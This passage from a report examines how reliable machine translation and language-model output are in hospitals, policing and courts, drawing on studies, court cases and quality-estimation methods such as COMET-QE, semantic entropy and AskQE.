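| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | Four instructions written for the study | Average scores of 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5 across Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which languages they tested. Every study that included Spanish found that machine translation did well in it, so a researcher who tested only Spanish would reach a much more favourable conclusion than one who tested Somali. The amount of digital text in a language only roughly predicts how well machine translation will do. Brewster and colleagues class Bengali as underrepresented online, yet GPT-4o's Bengali translations averaged 3.6 for overall quality, compared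 with 3.5 for those by professionals. A hospital therefore has to test each language it plans to use.

The studies also measured error rates over different units of text. Kong and colleagues scored sentences, while Martos and colleagues scored sections that might contain several. If 10% of sentences had an error and each section had four sentences, 34% of sections would contain at least one. This explains some of the difference between the two sets of Chinese results, but not all of the 52% rate. Different software, different texts or a stricter definition of error could explain the rest.

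The kind of text may also affect accuracy. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weaker Russian results in Kong's study to long, complicated sentences and unusual wording by clinicians. It also reports that up to 6% of the Russian instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. But if the software translated the same English sentences into both languages, their complexity alone would not explain why the Russian translations were worse than the Spanish ones.

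In Vietnamese translations, Wu and colleagues found no potentially harmful errors, whereas the Seattle translators found clinically impactful errors in 41% of machine-translated sections. Wu's study used four instructions of only 65 to 109 words each, had one translator judge all the output in each language, and included no professional translation for comparison.

Across all three languages, the same study found five potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4. Several involved abbreviations that the software mistranslated or left unexplained. The study is weak evidence that ChatGPT-4 was safe, however, because ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, and finding no such errors in 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in four.

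Good average scores can also hide dangerous translation errors. Researchers at the University of Colorado compared clinicians' judgements of Spanish translations by language models with automatic scores, some of which count the words a translation shares with a reference version. Lammert (2026), in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, reports that the automatic scores often failed to catch wrong medication instructions, missing warnings about when to return, and errors of negation. One of the researchers, Yanjun Gao, gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food", which still gets a high score because nearly all the words match.

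The systems in these comparisons date from around 2024. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but improvement in Spanish or Chinese may be weak evidence of improvement in Somali or Armenian, where the older systems made many more errors.

### What correction by a professional added

The strongest results in Brewster's study came from having a professional translator correct each GPT-4o translation, rather than from the machine or a professional working alone. Other professionals translated the same texts from scratch, and 42 bilingual linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the versions without knowing their origin. The corrected versions matched those translated from scratch for overall quality in Arabic, Chinese and Somali and beat them in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish.

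For Armenian, post-editing raised GPT-4o's average overall quality score from 2.4 to 3.9 out of 5, above the 3.6 for professional translations. Across all six languages, the raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

Post-editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 minutes for translation from scratch. The saving was much smaller for Armenian (11.2 minutes compared with 13.0), which makes sense because the Armenian output needed a lot of correction.

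Somali does not fit this pattern. GPT-4o's Somali translations were also among its worst, but post-editing took only 3.9 minutes per text, compared with 21 minutes for translation from scratch. Somali was the language in which linguists rated the post-edited versions below the professional ones for both adequacy and fluency, although the scores were high. The post-editors may have worked too quickly and missed errors that a more suspicious reader would have caught. Differences between individual translators could also explain the result, and the ratings do not show how many errors remained.

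Faster translation may not get the instructions to the family before they leave, since the translation times exclude administrative steps such as waiting in a queue. Martos and colleagues note that hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes, but that it more often takes days. US rules require a qualified person to review machine translations of critical medical texts, so a hospital that wants same-day instructions needs a translator on call as well as software.

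### Speech in the consulting room

Researchers have studied spoken translation much less. The software usually recognises the speech, translates it and reads the result aloud in a synthetic voice, which pronounces mistranslations as clearly as correct translations.

*There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack et al., 2026) compared Google Translate's voice function with qualified medical interpreters. Both translated 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded appointments into six languages. Other translators translated the results back into English, and a clinician who did not know whether each translation came from Google Translate or an interpreter judged whether any differences mattered medically.

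| Languages | Clinically wrong: app | Clinically wrong: interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Vietnamese | 4 of 28 (14%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili | 24 of 56 (43%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

The app omitted information, mistranslated names of medicines and sometimes reversed the meaning. The large gap between the app and the interpreters is unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain because each language had only 14 passages and translating back into English can add errors. In Amharic, reviewers marked nine of the interpreters' passages and six of the app's as linguistically wrong, and the translation back into English may have caused some of those faults.

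The test also differed from a consultation in ways that could make the app seem better or worse than it would be in practice. One of the researchers read the doctors' words into the app, without the noise and interruptions of a clinic. But in a consultation, a patient can look puzzled, ask a question or give an answer that makes no sense, and the doctor can try again.

Feinberg and colleagues tested only what doctors say to patients, and the studies of discharge instructions also tested translation out of English. Fluency can mislead the doctor only when the software translates the patient's answers into English. If it translated an answer meaning "My chest has hurt since yesterday" as "My chest hurt yesterday", the doctor would hear a normal answer and might think the pain had stopped. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review in which error rates were higher for translation into English and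 for longer discussions, but they describe the evidence on live interpretation as sparse.

### Words nobody said

Speech recognition software can add made-up text even when everyone speaks the same language. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to produce or understand language. About 1% of the transcribed segments contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these additions explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people.

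Whisper invented text more often when a speaker paused for a large share of the recording. Silence gives it little audio to work from, so it can produce likely words instead, as a translation model does when its source is unclear. Patients who are breathless, confused or recovering from a stroke may pause a lot, which could make invented text more common in their transcripts. However, the recordings were not medical consultations, and the 1% rate applies to the version of Whisper tested.

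Later research on ambient scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note, has found mostly good effects on workload. Briva-Iglesias cites one study in which the software shortened simulated consultations and improved documentation, and another in which clinicians who used it reported less burnout and did less paperwork after hours. Lukac and colleagues (2025), however, found only modest time savings, and users reported occasional clinically significant errors.

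Scribe software must also work out who said what. If a patient's daughter mentions her own diabetes and the software attributes the remark to the patient, the note will be well written but will list diabetes as the patient's diagnosis. The doctor who was in the room may catch the error when reading the note, but is less likely to at the end of a shift, after several similar appointments. The next doctor to open the record didn't hear the conversation and can't check the note against it.

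Errors can also enter when a model rewrites an accurate record for the patient. *The quality and safety of using generative AI* describes a test in which GPT-3.5 turned 100 hospital discharge summaries into instructions in plainer language. Reviewers found potentially harmful problems caused by the model in 18 of them. Six contained hallucinations and three introduced new medications, so at least half of the 18 had some other fault. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the 18% rate should not be used as an estimate for current models. Simpler wording does not make an added medication easier to notice, because the patient can understand the instruction without knowing that no doctor gave it.

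### Why hospitals use the software anyway

For many patients, the realistic alternative to machine translation is instructions in English. Wu and colleagues cite research in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Imperial College London reports that staff in north-west London do not consistently use interpreters when patients go home. Many families get the information in English or through unverified, informal translation. A translation with one error may serve such a family better than a sheet they cannot read, depending on the error.

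Mc Donagh reports in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* that the Dublin hospital hired interpreters that many times in a year and then began seeking quotes for a technological alternative. Software is most attractive in emergency departments, where staff cannot book an interpreter before a patient arrives.

In 2024, Northern Ireland's Southern Trust began piloting a pocket translation device in two emergency departments and in GP practices. According to Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024), the device handles up to 108 languages in speech or text and has helped staff communicate with patients. Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* mentions its use for people who arrive without an appointment. The number of languages doesn't indicate how well the device translates each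 one, and the hospital studies suggest that quality could vary widely between languages.

A larger trial began in Australia in 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, reports that a Melbourne health network is developing and evaluating a live translation tool with the company Heidi. Forty-five percent of the network's patients speak a language other than English at home. The trial starts with ten common languages, which makes it feasible to test each one properly.

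Emergency departments are also adopting automatic note-taking. Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reports that a pilot in Leeds helped to free up clinicians' time. This benefit matters in a crowded department, but it is easier to observe than an invented symptom in a note, which may go unnoticed for months.

In the Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, Emerson (2026) argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Emergency medicine is demanding, but it has an advantage over an asylum office or a discharge sheet because the patient and the doctor are together and can point, repeat a question or look for the injury. A device might work well there and still be unsafe for translating written instructions that a patient follows alone at home.

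### From a wrong sentence to a harmed patient

In studies of translated instructions, translators or clinicians judge what harm an error might do. The studies do not track what patients do with the instructions. An error harms a patient only if the patient reads the sentence, believes it and acts on it before anyone corrects the mistake. A pharmacist's label, a relative who speaks English or the patient's own common sense may prevent the harm.

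Fluency could affect whether a patient acts on an error, so the translations with the most errors may not be the most dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of 100 discharge sheets in one language contain a serious error, but most are so garbled that only 10% of the patients who receive those 90 sheets follow the wrong advice. Nine patients then act on an error. In another language, only 20 of 100 sheets contain a serious error, but the text is fluent and 60% of those patients follow the wrong advice, so 12 act on an error. The 81 patients who ignored the garbled advice may still have missed advice they needed. But a hospital cannot tell from any published error rate for discharge instructions which of these two situations it is in.

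Briva-Iglesias cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which adults who did not share a language with their clinicians had higher odds of readmission and of returning to the emergency department. The differences were smaller when patients had access to verified interpretation. Researchers could compare the same outcomes for patients given machine-translated, post-edited and professionally translated discharge instructions. Readmissions have many causes, though, so such a study would need many patients to detect the effect of a few wrong sentences.

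A smaller study could look at patients' behaviour directly. An interpreter could telephone patients two days after discharge, ask which medicines they were taking and how often, and compare their answers with the doctor's original English instructions. The interpreter could correct any mistake during the call. Hospitals that already hand out machine translations could do this without exposing anyone to additional errors.

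## Errors in policing and the courts

Police officers and lawyers also act on machine-generated text, and their mistakes are often better documented in public than a hospital's. A defendant's lawyer has a reason to look for a mistranslation, and a judge who rules on it usually explains the decision in writing.

### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His Arabic caption was a morning greeting. According to the newspaper Haaretz, quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

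Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that police read the caption and the photograph together as a threat because attackers had used bulldozers before. The police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement, discovered the mistake while questioning him, and released him. Gizmodo reports that the questioning lasted several hours.

Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Checking the one-word caption would have taken seconds. According to Arab News in *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed the mistaken arrest and release but would neither confirm nor deny the rest of Haaretz's account. Haaretz is therefore the only source for the skipped check, but the claim is plausible because most Arabic speakers would probably have recognised the greeting.

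Fluency mattered little here because a two-word command leaves almost no room for clumsy grammar. The photograph probably did more to make the translation believable, much as some mistranslations in the museum experiment led visitors to pictures that matched the wrong text. The photograph showed a man holding a coffee, which fits "good morning" at least as well, but the officers did not have that translation.

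Commenters on Language Log, a linguistics blog, identified the word as short for a colloquial blessing, "may God make them spend the morning well". The word is one letter away from another that means "may he slaughter them", and the verb in the blessing also has a rare dictionary sense of attacking in the morning. Either could explain the error. One commenter suspected that the greeting was too colloquial to appear often in the software's training data, which would make this another error caused by dialect.

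### A request to search a car in Kansas

American police who want to search a car without a warrant need another legal ground, such as the driver's consent. Prosecutors have to prove that the driver understood the request and agreed freely. If they cannot, the judge may suppress the evidence, which means the prosecution can't use it at trial.

In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered a traffic stop in which Trooper Ryan Wolting spoke no Spanish and Omar Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on the laptop in his patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. Wolting testified that he asked to search the car, pointed to his eyes and then to the car, and that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go". Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine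 and cocaine.

Wolting remembered typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate rendered the first as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The Spanish is grammatical, but "buscar" means to look for something, so the question is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Translating the Spanish back into English with the software (backtranslation) produced "Can I find the car".

Cruz-Zamora's car was right there, so he would have had to guess what the question meant, and he may have guessed correctly. By Wolting's account, he told the trooper not to steal his money, which suggests that he expected Wolting to go into the car. But he could have expected a search without knowing that he could refuse it, and he testified that he did not believe he could tell Wolting to stop.

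The judge suppressed the drugs because prosecutors had not shown that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so the judge could not tell which question the "yes" had answered. The patrol car's camera had recorded the driver's replies. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine times when he said he did not understand. According to the transcript, he said so moments before the "yes".

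Prosecutors also argued that Wolting had trusted the translation in good faith. American courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The prosecutors pointed out that someone who didn't speak Spanish could never tell whether a translation was accurate, whether by software or a live interpreter. That is true, but an officer can still consider how reliable the source is, and Wolting agreed that a live interpreter would be more reliable. The judge thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search.

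Wolting judged whether the driver understood him by the driver's answers, which he felt were "appropriate". This check helps only if the officer acts on signs of confusion. Wolting rephrased some questions, but he still took the next "yes" as consent.

### Why other courts accepted the consent

The Kansas prosecutors cited a Texas case, *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), in which an officer had used Google Translate to find the phrase "Puedo buscar?" The Texas judge accepted that the phrase was imprecise but allowed the evidence. The officer had also asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, calls the results of the two cases mixed.

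In a more recent case, *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit also sided with the police, upholding a search in Kentucky after a driver nodded at a request made through Google Translate. He had answered earlier questions in English without seeming confused. On appeal, he argued that Google Translate can get even simple sentences wrong, and supplied screenshots in which it translated "search" as the Spanish for "register". But he had no evidence that this had happened at the roadside, and the appeal court could overturn the trial judge's findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong. The lack of evidence about the translation counted against the driver, whereas in the Kansas case it had counted against the prosecution. A saved copy of the screen could have shown what each driver read.

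The Kentucky trooper testified that Spanish speakers generally understood the translations and were obviously confused when they did not. But he would have had no way of noticing drivers who misunderstood a fluent question and nodded anyway. A nod is weak evidence of understanding, since a driver facing a police officer may agree to something he has only half understood.

If the word in the screenshots was "registrar", the translation may have been right, because the word can mean to register but is also an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a place. The same word came up in a federal case in Pennsylvania, *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021). Extracts in *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent* show that the judge refused to assume "registrar" meant "to search", because prosecutors had offered no evidence that it did. A court needs a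 witness who knows the language to say whether a translation is accurate, or it may reject a correct translation or accept a wrong one.

The judge in *Ramirez-Mendoza* had other reasons to find the consent invalid. According to the transcript, Google Translate had also turned the officer's question into a statement that he would like to search, which a driver could easily take as an order. The judge wrote that the app "need only fail once" to undo a suspect's consent, and that a tool that generally works may still be wrong in a particular instance. If 95% of translated requests were accurate, about 50 in every 1,000 would still be wrong. The app had also already produced nonsense during the same stop, which should have lowered the officer's trust in its fluent translations too.

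Despite the ruling on consent, the judge let prosecutors use the fentanyl the officer had found. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* explains that the officer had several other grounds for suspicion, including a driving licence that belonged to someone else. These gave him a legal basis to search the car without consent.

In the Superior Court of Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (2021), a state trooper also had clear reason to doubt his translation app. He and the driver passed a phone back and forth, and the app reduced one long Spanish answer to nonsense that began "you already see the see a bear for the girl". The trooper had a Spanish consent form in his car but used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage. The driver said yes, then opened a bag when the trooper pointed to it. The bag contained marijuana.

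Nine judges held that this was not valid consent, and so upheld the suppression of the evidence. A year earlier, a three-judge panel of the same court had decided the opposite in *Com. v. Carmenates, V* (2020), reasoning that the two men had understood each other well enough through the app and gestures. The court withdrew that decision and reheard the case. A professionally translated consent form would have avoided much of the dispute. The request to search is the same at every stop, so it needs to be translated only once.

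### Interpreting in the courtroom

Those rulings all concern roadside conversations. At the hearings that followed, the courts relied on human interpreters. Two professional interpreters gave evidence in Kansas, and Carmenates testified through a translator.

A shortage of human interpreters may tempt courts to try software. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, according to Austin (2026) in *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*. The software would suit a courtroom better than a roadside, because a courtroom is quieter and lawyers can ask a witness to repeat an answer. But American court transcripts usually record only the English version of a witness's answers. If software translated "my father hit me" as "my boss hit me", the transcript would read normally, and a judge on appeal would need a recording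 of the original answer to discover the error.

### Citations that refer to nothing

Courts have far more experience with errors in English text written by language models, especially invented case citations. A citation identifies an earlier decision by the names of the parties, the volume and page of the law reports, the court and the year. For example, the invented citation "Harlow v. Coastal Freight Co., 987 F.3d 1422 (9th Cir. 2021)" has all of these in the correct form.

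A language model learns that form from many real citations and can reproduce it, even matching the volume to the right year. But the form does not determine the page number, so a model with no real case to draw on will supply a plausible number, like the "eight" in the dosing example. Even one wrong digit in a citation sends the reader to a different case or to nothing.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Most involved people representing themselves. The figure comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*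 (Robert, 2026) notes that the database includes other hallucinated content as well as fake citations.

Lee's count of UK cases involving AI-hallucinated or false citations also rose, from 76 by early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Both totals include suspected as well as confirmed cases.

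These counts do not show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because the total number of AI-assisted filings is unknown. Use of AI tools has grown quickly. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of cases could therefore rise even as the share of faulty filings falls. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fake citations.

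After finding fictitious citations in three filings, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). i24NEWS reports in *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) that Israel's High Court has rebuked a lawyer for relying on hallucinated material, and that US federal judges have warned against trusting AI blindly.

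A brief can also misstate the law while citing only real cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Someone had to read the cases to find these errors, because confirming that they existed would not have been enough.

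### Haste, fluency and the ability to check

A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, and the Free Law Project builds free tools that check AI's work against real court records. An official who cannot read the original language of a translated statement has no similar way to check the translation.

This difference also affects which errors become known. Opposing lawyers and judges routinely look up the cases in a brief, so an invented one has a good chance of being caught, but a mistranslated asylum statement may never reach anyone who can read the original. The 2,000 decisions therefore do not show that invented citations are more common or more harmful than misleading translations.

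Invented citations persist, which shows that being able to check them is not enough. Haste is the obvious explanation for lawyers, who know how to look up a case and have seen the problem publicized for three years, since *Mata*. It explains less about people representing themselves, many of whom may not know that a chatbot can invent a case or where to look one up.

Fluency may still be part of the reason lawyers fail to check generated citations. A lawyer who is short of time has to decide what to leave unchecked, and a well-formed citation gives her no reason to check it, while one with no page number might. But the court decisions do not show whether people who failed to check would have checked a clumsier draft, so they cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of haste.

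Penalties, or software that looks up every citation before filing, could keep many invented cases out of court filings, whether the cause is haste or fluency. Penalties could also make police officers more willing to call an interpreter. But with no interpreter available, neither penalties nor more time would have helped Wolting read "¿Puedo buscar el auto?"

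## Estimating quality without a correct answer to compare

A trooper who cannot read Spanish could still act on a reliable warning that a translation is probably wrong. Quality estimation software is meant to provide that warning by automatically scoring a translation without a correct one to compare it with. The score helps only if it falls when the meaning is wrong, and every known way of calculating it misses some errors.

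### Doubt inside the translation model

A translation model already calculates a probability for every token it writes, so the cheapest score is an average of those probabilities. Software usually averages their logarithms. For a translation of T tokens:

score = (1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Averaging token probabilities can hide one doubtful word. Suppose a model gives nine of a sentence's ten tokens a probability of 95% but gives the tenth, the number of tablets, only 20%. The geometric mean is 81%. A sentence in which every token gets 80%, perhaps because each word has good synonyms, scores lower even if it is correct. Using the lowest probability in the sentence would expose the doubtful number, but it would also flag correct words that have good synonyms, such as "tablets" where "pills" would also fit.

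Software can get round the synonym problem by producing the same translation several times, with some randomness, and checking whether the versions agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping versions that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of versions in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Ten versions that differ only in using "tablets" or "pills" form one group and score 0. If six have "every six hours" and four have "every eight hours", the score is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. A second model usually does the grouping, so the method fails if that model puts the two dosing intervals in the same group.

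Repeating a translation reveals a model's uncertainty but not its confident mistakes. A model that always translates "constipado" as "constipated" will produce ten matching versions and a score of 0. A different program might not make the same mistake, so an official with a translated Pashto statement could run the original through a second one. If one version had "I" where the other had "we", she would know to ask an interpreter.

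Users can also ask a language model how likely its translation is to be correct. The reply is also generated text, and may have little to do with how often the model is right. For trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues instead used the probability the model assigned to the word "true" as the measure of confidence.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts N outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of outputs in the bin, n_b:

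ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is an invented example with 100 translations in three bins.

| Bin | Translations | Average confidence | Correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 98% | 54 (90%) | 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 |
| Middle | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| Low | 10 | 50% | 6 (60%) | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 |

The total is 0.088, so confidence is off by 8.8 percentage points on average. The formula treats overconfidence in the high bin and underconfidence in the low bin alike, though the six errors in the high bin are the most likely to reach a patient. The result also depends on how the translations are divided into bins. If the researcher put all 100 in one bin, the result would fall to 6.8 points, the difference between average confidence (87.8%) and accuracy (81%).

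### Estimators trained on human judgements

COMET-QE and its successor COMETKiwi convert the source and the translation into lists of numbers and predict a quality score from them. Developers trained them on translations that people had scored. They can therefore detect a mismatch in meaning even when the translation model was confident, but they are less reliable on languages and subjects rare in their training data.

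Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used COMET-QE to score Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions. They divided the scores, which run from −1 to 1, into three labels, using a bilingual physician's judgements of 125 other sentences to set the boundaries. The boundaries were 0.072 and 0.101, so a change of 0.03 could move a translation from the worst label to the best.

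Three bilingual physicians agreed that nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. COMET-QE labeled two of these as consistent with the source in meaning and five more as keeping most of the meaning. It gave only two the worst label. One of those was the single life-threatening translation, a garbled sentence about seizure medicines whose error a Chinese reader might have noticed anyway. The researchers had deliberately chosen error-prone sentences, and 28 is too few to estimate how often COMET-QE would miss such errors in practice.

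A later model, xCOMET, also marks the words it identifies as errors and grades each error as minor, major or critical. This can show a bilingual reviewer where to look, but an omission leaves no words in the translation to mark. In the experiment in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), people saw xCOMET's highlights or, if it had marked nothing, the message "AI did not detect any errors". That message could easily have appeared with a leaflet that left out "unless you feel sick".

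### Language models as judges

Developers can also prompt a general language model to find and grade a translation's errors. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) did this in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, using GPT-4.1 mini in separate passes for accuracy, fluency, and consistency in names and terms. The model received the translation in every pass but the source only in the accuracy pass, because including the source in the other two might have led it to judge meaning as well.

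A language model used as a judge needs no special training data and can explain the errors it reports. But it may misread the source text in the same way as the translation system, especially if the same model does both jobs.

### How a good score can contain a grave error

Most of these methods produce a single score, which can be high even when the software has found the error. Under the WMT26 (2026) rules for converting marked errors into scores, a translation starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. "Take more than two tablets a day", missing its "not", would score 90 if the software marked only the faulty words, as one major error. A correct instruction with five awkward phrases, each marked as a minor error, would score lower, at 87.5.

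Averaging over a document hides the error further. If the other 19 sentences of a leaflet are perfect, the leaflet scores 99.5, and a hospital that rejects anything below 95 would send it out. For instructions about medicines, the most serious error in the document is a better guide than the average. WMT26 also has a task in which software must detect whether a passage contains any errors, which is closer to what the hospital needs to know.

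### Translating the translation back

Doctors who cannot read a translation already use backtranslation to check it, perhaps because translation apps let them swap the languages with one click. Mehandru and colleagues note that backtranslation combines errors from both translations and that the second translation can correct an error from the first.

Suppose a doctor writes "Take once a day with food", and the software translating it into Spanish leaves "once" untranslated. In Spanish, "once" means eleven. The table shows three possible outcomes.

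| Spanish that the patient reads | What it means | English that the doctor sees | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tome once al día con comida. | Take eleven a day with food. | Take eleven a day with food. | Reveals the error |
| Tome once al día con comida. | Take eleven a day with food. | Take once a day with food. | Hides the error |
| Tome una vez al día con comida. | Take once a day with food. | Drink once a day with food. | Adds an error |

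In the second row, the backtranslation hides an error in the Spanish. "Once a day" is far more common than "eleven a day" in English instructions, so a model that relies on English patterns may restore the original wording. In the third row, the Spanish is correct, but "tomar" can mean either "take" or "drink", so the doctor may reject a good translation.

Backtranslation is no use to a recipient who can't read the original language. If an asylum official has an English translation of a Pashto statement, translating it back gives her Pashto text that she can't read.

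### Asking questions about both versions

Even when a backtranslation reveals an error, a busy doctor may miss it in a page of text. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) turns the comparison between source and backtranslation into questions. A language model lists the facts in the source, and a second program discards any that do not follow from the source. Another model uses the remaining facts to write roughly three questions per sentence, then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation.

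For the mistranslated instruction, with a backtranslation that reveals the error, the result might look like this.

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the backtranslation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often should you take it? | Once a day | Eleven a day | 0.67 |
| What should you take it with? | Food | Food | 1.00 |

AskQE's score is the average similarity D between the paired answers to its N questions:

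AskQE = (1/N) × Σᵢ D(answer from sourceᵢ, answer from backtranslationᵢ)

"Once a day" and "eleven a day" share two of their three words, so the score is (0.67 + 1.00)/2 = 0.83. This is fairly high for a dangerous instruction, though a doctor who reads the first row of the table will see the problem at once. If the error had not appeared in the backtranslation, every answer would have matched and the score would have been 1.

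Ki and colleagues chose backtranslation because language models answer questions more reliably within English than across languages. They argue that a good translation system is unlikely to mask errors when translating back into English, and at worst will make AskQE too cautious. That seems optimistic for errors like "once", where the correct English is also the most likely.

Because the questions come from the source, AskQE can catch an omission, which leaves a question without a matching answer. A new sentence added in the translation might go undetected, since no question would cover it. In tests with artificial errors, AskQE also had trouble detecting changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

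On biomedical translations with natural errors, AskQE's decisions to accept or reject matched those based on professional annotations 75.75% of the time, compared with 63.77% for xCOMET's score. But AskQE's result depended heavily on the method used to compare answers. Replacing word overlap with a measure of similar meaning lowered agreement to 63.77%, the same as xCOMET's. Average scores differed only slightly between translations with no real error (0.736) and those with a critical one (0.688). The accuracy figures also do not show what share of the bad translations AskQE accepted.

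### How accurate the estimators are

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison, covering 48 automatic scoring systems and 16 language pairs. It reports how often each scoring system ranked two translations of the same passage as human annotators did, including ties, and how well each ranked whole translation systems. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had a human translation, though none of the estimators in the table used it.

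| Estimator | Method | Ranking two translations | Ranking whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-v2 | Language model judge, ten scores combined | 53.3% | 81.1% |
| MetricX-25-QE | Trained on human judgements | 52.4% | 68.1% |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained, but given only the translation | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model judge | 48.9% | 84.9% |
| COMETKiwi | Trained on human judgements | 48.4% | 52.6% |
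| UvA-MT | Average token probability | 46.4% | 46.6% |

Guessing would score about 40% in the first column, because ties count as a third possible answer, and about 50% in the second. GPT-4.1 could therefore help a hospital choose between translation programs, but it picked the better of two translations of a discharge sheet not much more often than guessing would. The passages were long and deliberately difficult, so estimators may do better on simple instructions.

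A translation program can also learn to get high scores from an estimator without translating more accurately. When Lavie and colleagues excluded translation systems whose developers might have tuned them with automatic scores, MetricX-25-QE's result for ranking systems rose from 68.1% to 74.7%. A hospital should therefore be wary of a high score from an estimator that the vendor used in training.

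Marking the exact location of errors was harder. Lavie and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of marked text that was wrong with the share of wrong text that the software marked. The best system averaged 13.5% and marked only about 11% of the text that annotators considered wrong, even though it usually had a human translation for comparison. A second human annotator averaged 47.5%, but only 12% in both Japanese and Chinese, so some of the low scores reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

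The estimators also missed many catastrophic translations, meaning those that annotators scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, the second annotator detected them with an F1 of 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 55% for COMETKiwi. Many of these Serbian translations were in the wrong script rather than wrong in meaning. COMETKiwi's 84% for Egyptian Arabic overstates its ability, because an estimator that received only the English source scored 76%. Software could do well by flagging nearly every Arabic translation because so many of them were bad.

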